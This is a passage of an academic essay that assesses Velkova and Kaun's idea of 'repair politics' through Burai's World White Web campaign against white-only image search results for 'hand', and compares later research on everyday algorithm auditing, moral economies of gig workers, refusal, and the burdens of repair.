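Velkova and Kaun's definition refers to correcting biased output, but this doesn't exclude Stormfront, whose members would no doubt say that the usual pages about King were the biased ones. Honesty is a more promising test, because Burai announced what she was doing and her photographs were what they appeared to be, whereas Stormfront disguised its page. This test would rule out the King site, but not a racist campaign that was open about its aims. The term "repair politics" therefore describes a technique, and whether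 a particular repair is good depends on a separate argument about what people ought to find when they search.

Google can't easily block the technique either. Gillespie rejects the usual distinction between gaming a search engine and genuinely attracting links, because nearly everyone who publishes online wants people to find their work, and many ask others to link to it. A filter strict enough to catch every coordinated campaign would probably have caught Burai's, in which many sites posted the same files at one person's request.

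### How far this answers Lash

Velkova and Kaun concede Lash's point that algorithmic power may be ontological, but they argue that it is also media power, which activists have plenty of experience fighting.

Velkova and Kaun report Lash as saying that resistance has become more difficult. Burai's success would refute a claim that resistance is impossible, but it fits Lash's claim quite well, since she needed international news coverage to change the results for one word. The generative rules that produced those results, which were what Lash worried about, did not change.

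The case counts against Lash's claim that politics was moving from norms to facts. Burai disputed the norm that "a hand" means a white hand, and this older kind of politics could still change an algorithm's output, at least on this occasion.

Neither article shows how often such campaigns work, because neither counts the ones that never reached the first page. Velkova and Kaun call Burai's success "unusual", and the artists and activists they discuss are people who got results. Savage's page stayed on top for nearly a decade (Velkova and Kaun say more than a decade), which shows that a change can last. But he had a syndicated column and a devoted readership, and his page still fell when Google updated its system, apparently for reasons that had nothing to do with him.

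## How later research has used and disputed the idea

The publisher's page for Velkova and Kaun's article has recorded at least 18,350 views and 56 citations in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications. Researchers still cite it, including in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a paper on demands for accountability over AI. But many of the citations are brief and use the article's terms more than its case study of image search. Researchers wanted a name for what users do to algorithms, and they applied it to hotel guests and food couriers, whose problems had little to do with image search.

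### Users who find the fault

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, cite Velkova and Kaun for the idea of algorithmic resistance and extend it to discovering that something is wrong. Experts usually run the audits that test systems for harmful behaviour, and they miss some problems. One team spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday auditing" for users noticing and investigating such behaviour while using a system, and regard it as a form of everyday resistance in James Scott's sense.

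They searched news and social media and found 15 cases, including Noble's search for "black girls". They studied four closely, with very uneven results.

In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a colleague with darker skin. Twitter's software, which cropped wide pictures to the part people were most likely to look at, showed only him, even after he swapped the two sides of the picture. Thousands of people joined in. In one test, users put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the software showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that his red tie was the reason, so users swapped the ties, but the software still showed McConnell. The press reported the story, and Twitter said it would rely less on the model and give users more control over cropping.

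A complaint in January 2019 that the same software had cut off two women's heads, but not the heads of the men beside them, attracted few people and had little effect.

Small business owners had suspected since 2011 that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's forums and got plenty of publicity, but their lawsuits failed for lack of evidence. (Shen and colleagues mention almost 700 lawsuits, but an article they cite for this is about nearly 700 complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission.) On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that its overall score was still 2.5 out of 10. They couldn't talk to each other on the site, so they complained in their reviews, and almost nobody else noticed. Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests choose the overall score themselves,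 which Shen and colleagues think was probably an indirect result.

Burai's first searches, including the one she asked a friend in South Africa to repeat, were a small audit of this kind. But she then corrected the results herself, while Twitter and Booking.com made their own corrections. Shen and colleagues therefore give users a smaller role than Velkova and Kaun do, and probably a more realistic one. A company can change how it treats every picture, whereas Burai could change the results for only one word, but users then depend on the company being willing to act.

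The four cases give only mixed support to Velkova and Kaun's view that resistance needs press coverage. Publicity seems to have persuaded Twitter to act, but the business owners on Yelp had publicity and lost, and the Booking.com guests got a change with hardly any publicity. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and a search of news and social media will mostly find complaints that got attention. Several of the 15 "everyday" auditors, including Noble, were also professional researchers.

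### Whose idea of fairness

Bonini and Treré (2024), in *Algorithms of Resistance*, object that Velkova and Kaun cover only explicit resistance. Much of their own book is about people who don't want to challenge a platform and just want a slightly better deal from it. For example, on days when Uber Eats sent him no work, Ankush, a 23-year-old courier in Delhi, ordered a meal from a second phone and waited outside the restaurant until the app gave him the delivery. He then cancelled the order as the customer, got his money back and kept the food. He saw the meal as compensation, because the platform had hired so many couriers that he was getting fewer orders.

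Bonini and Treré explain such behaviour with the historian E. P. Thompson's idea of a moral economy. Thompson argued that English food rioters in the eighteenth century acted on a shared view of what bread ought to cost, not just out of hunger, and forced merchants and millers to sell at that price. Uber drivers at Heathrow Airport do something similar when they agree to log out together, so that the app detects a shortage and raises the fare. Uber forbids this, but the drivers think the higher price is the fair one.

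Whether people call a practice "gaming" or "optimisation" depends on whose moral economy they accept, though platforms have far more power to get others to use their label. Bonini and Treré combine this idea with de Certeau's distinction between tactics and strategies, which they treat as a difference in resources. They arrive at four types of "algorithmic agency", their term for the ability to make an algorithm serve one's own needs.

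| | In line with the platform's moral economy | At odds with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic:** plenty of time, money and expertise | A firm hires a search optimiser to improve its page | An agency controlled by a government pays for a troll farm |
| **Tactical:** little of any of these | An Airbnb host deletes a listing with bad reviews and posts it afresh | Uber drivers log out together to raise the fare |

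Burai is hard to place in this table. She consulted search optimisers, but as a student asking for advice, not a firm buying a service. That puts her nearer the tactical end, although her plan was more deliberate than most tactics. The table's other distinction fits her less well. She followed Google's rules, which would put her on the left, but Bonini and Treré's left-hand column is for people who accept the platform's values without questioning them, and she questioned Google's results in the international press. Their scheme allows for partial rejection of a platform's values, but it still measures obedience and agreement on one scale. Velkova and Kaun's idea of complicit resistance is useful here because it describes someone who obeys without agreeing.

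Bonini and Treré improve on the article in one respect. Velkova and Kaun left open who decides that a result is broken, and the concept of a moral economy gives at least a partial answer, which is a group with a shared sense of what is fair. This can't be the whole answer, since troll farms have their own morality. At the farms that one of the authors studied in the Middle East, employees had to produce at least seventy tweets and three hundred Facebook comments a day against a regime's opponents. But Bonini and Treré don't have to call this resistance, because they adopt a definition under which resistance comes from people in a subordinate position, or from others acting on their behalf or in solidarity with them. That definition excludes a government attacking its critics and easily includes Burai. White supremacists who push a page up Google's results would presumably claim to be oppressed,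 but that is a factual claim that others can check.

They also distinguish resistance *to* algorithms, such as a protest against facial recognition, from resistance *through* them. Burai did both, because she complained about Google's ranking and used that same ranking to correct it.

Milan (2024), in *Resistance in the data-driven society*, sorts resistance into six tactics. She classes self-defence, subversion and avoidance as defensive, and literacy, counter-imagination and advocacy campaigning as productive. Her examples of subversion include users who flood a platform with images to change the dominant narrative, which is close to what Burai did with her photographs. The press release was plainly advocacy. Milan adds that digital channels have made it possible to reach the public without traditional media, though audiences are more scattered. Burai, however, still needed news sites to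 reach the top of Google.

### Employees and courts

Kaun's later work moved from search engines to the Swedish welfare state. In 2023 she and Liminga wrote about welfare service centres, where staff help people in person with services that have moved online. They called the centres "analog interfaces" of the digital welfare state and described the staff's work as maintenance, repair and care.

Unlike Burai, an employee who does this is paid, belongs to the institution, and will be there when the next person arrives with the same problem. In de Certeau's terms she has a base, so her repairs can last. They are harder to describe as resistance, though, because helping someone through a bad online form also lets the agency keep using it. This complicity is part of her job, whereas Burai chose it as a method.

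Kaun also studied a legal dispute in Trelleborg, a town in southern Sweden that had automated decisions about social assistance. The municipality refused to give a journalist the source code, and a court ruled that the public had a right to see it. A court order binds an institution even without press coverage, and this one gave the public access to the rules themselves, whereas Burai dealt only with results. Access to the code does not correct it, however, and the ruling rested on Sweden's law on access to official documents, which applies to public bodies and would not have helped against Google. Litigation against a private platform can easily fail, as the Yelp cases did, because people outside the company seldom have the evidence a court requires.

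### Repairs that leave the system alone

Ganesh and Moss (2022), in *Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms*, are suspicious of corrections in general. They argue that the dominant kind of resistance "filters up", meaning that people document a harm and big technology companies translate the complaint into a design fix. They look at three cases in which companies responded to harms that marginalised groups had documented. They instead defend refusal, which draws on feminist organising, decolonial thought and a new Luddism. People who refuse ask what place a technology should have in their lives before they ask how to improve it.

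Burai's complaint was partly about how white people see themselves, which no design fix could address. Google's later skin-tone filter is the kind of response Ganesh and Moss have in mind, though there is no evidence that she prompted it. Velkova and Kaun could answer that if Burai had refused to use Google, everyone else's results would have stayed the same, and that she didn't wait for her complaint to reach the company. This is a good answer about the pictures, but it doesn't address the worry that a company with better pictures will face fewer questions about its power.

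In *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, the editorial of a 2025 special issue of the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala connect this worry to an older argument by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner argued in the 1970s that a breakdown is a chance to see how a technology affects the world and to ask whether people want those effects. Anyone who repairs the technology has at least implicitly accepted its place in the world.

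A successful repair can also hide the fault. Kevin Carillon, who observed a public broadcaster's recommendation system for the special issue, found that staff fixed breakdowns to keep the system running without addressing the root cause, a practice he calls "patching". Breakdowns exposed some of the system's workings, and patching hid them again. Burai's photographs might have had the same effect, because someone who searches for "hand" and finds a mixture of skin tones has no reason to suspect there was ever a bias. The press coverage, however, made the bias known to people who had never searched for a hand. Winner's objection therefore applies much less to the whole campaign than it would to the photographs alone, or to anyone who copied her method without publicity.

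The editorial also draws on Christopher Henke and Benjamin Sims, who distinguish repair as maintenance, which protects an existing order, from repair as transformation, which rearranges it. Velkova and Kaun used "repair" for both. Which one Burai achieved depends on the order in question. Her campaign left Google's way of ranking pictures unchanged and even relied on it. But it did transform the results for "hand" for as long as the photographs stayed up, since there is no sign of an earlier, fairer state that she could have been restoring. Jackson's view of repair makes the distinction less sharp, because he thinks that change comes about through constant fixing. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala caution that transformation can serve the powerful just as well as maintenance can.

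The case for refusal is stronger for some systems than for others. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of what happens before organisations abandon an algorithm, finds that repair "from above", by the system's owners, has become a dominant response to algorithmic harm in both research and policy. It adds that some harms are not readily fixable, particularly when critics object to the existence of the system. A campaigner who thinks that the police should not use facial recognition gains nothing from a more accurate version. Burai had no objection to image search itself and wanted it to be better at finding a picture of a hand, so repair was a sensible response to her problem. But Velkova and Kaun present repair as a framework for resisting algorithms in general, and they need to say which cases it does not suit, which they don't do.

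### Who bears the burden

The fifth study in the special issue, Ruckenstein's *The Darker Qualities of Repair* (2025), examines the aftermath of Apotti, a data platform meant to improve Finnish healthcare. Ruckenstein read documents about the platform's aims and discussed it with physicians in a series of workshops. The platform disrupted their routines, and they had to keep compensating for it. She identifies three kinds of "darker" repair: corrective clicks, workflow fixes and cosmetic repair. The physicians found the tasks pointless, and the work took them away from patients. They learned little from it, and it didn't lead to meaningful improvements because the same problems came back.

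Burai's experience was much happier than the physicians'. She chose the task, finished it, and got a final project and a museum exhibition out of it, whereas they could hardly opt out of their hospital's software. Ruckenstein's findings cast doubt on the hope that many people could do what Burai did, but they don't show that she wasted her time. If users had to keep correcting one biased search after another, they would be in much the same position as the physicians. The people left out of the results would also have the most reason to correct them.

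*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) responds to this unfairness by moving from repair to reparation. The paper presents projects that use the experiences of the people most harmed by online abuse to build datasets for content moderation. It draws on a tradition in which those responsible for a wrong must acknowledge it and accept that justice requires putting it right. By this standard World White Web was at most half a reparation, because the results improved but Google admitted no wrong and did none of the work. Burai might not have minded, since she blamed society more than the company, but then it is unclear who owed the acknowledgement.

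### The people whom researchers miss

Velkova and Kaun set out to write about ordinary users, but the sociologist Thomas Zenkl doubts that studies like theirs can find them. In *Exploring Algorithmic Resistance and Breaching*, Zenkl (2024) cites their article's "complicit form of resistance" as one of many practices that scholars have called resistance. He objects that researchers mostly notice resistance that is organised, open and articulate. To appear in such a study, people usually have to know that an algorithm is at work and be able to talk about it. Many can't, and he cites a survey in which 61 per cent of Norwegians had little or no awareness of algorithms. He therefore calls research that depends on awareness "often unintentionally elitist".

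Burai, a design student who could get advice from specialists and coverage from international media, is a good example of the kind of person the critic means. Velkova and Kaun can reply that one success shows that users are not powerless. That answers the most pessimistic theorists, but it doesn't show that an average user could do the same, and Velkova and Kaun's article sometimes reads as if it did.

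As a remedy, Zenkl proposes borrowing the breaching experiment from sociology, in which a researcher disrupts an everyday routine to reveal the expectations behind it. Researchers would introduce friction into people's dealings with algorithmic systems and watch how they respond. Someone who ignored or worked around an automated result would count as resisting, even if she had never heard the word "algorithm". Zenkl also drops the requirement that people intend to resist. His approach would capture a good deal that Velkova and Kaun miss, but its definition is so loose that resistance becomes hard to tell from ordinary impatience with a machine, whereas Burai's case is unmistakable. Bonini and Treré also drop the requirement and have the same difficulty.

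In *(Re)assembling algorithmic resistance*, Zenkl (2026) reviews 106 works and sorts them into seven clusters by their conception of resistance. Three of the clusters are Algorithm Aversion, Mundane Opposition, and Epistemic and Ontological Refusal. World White Web fits awkwardly into all three, since Burai neither avoided nor refused Google's algorithm, and a campaign in the international press is hardly mundane. Zenkl also compares the works along six axes: intentionality, scale, visibility, materiality, temporality and relationality. On the first three, Burai's campaign was fully intentional, tiny in its direct effect on search, and highly visible. Zenkl wants researchers to look for quiet, habitual acts, which are nearly the opposite of her campaign.
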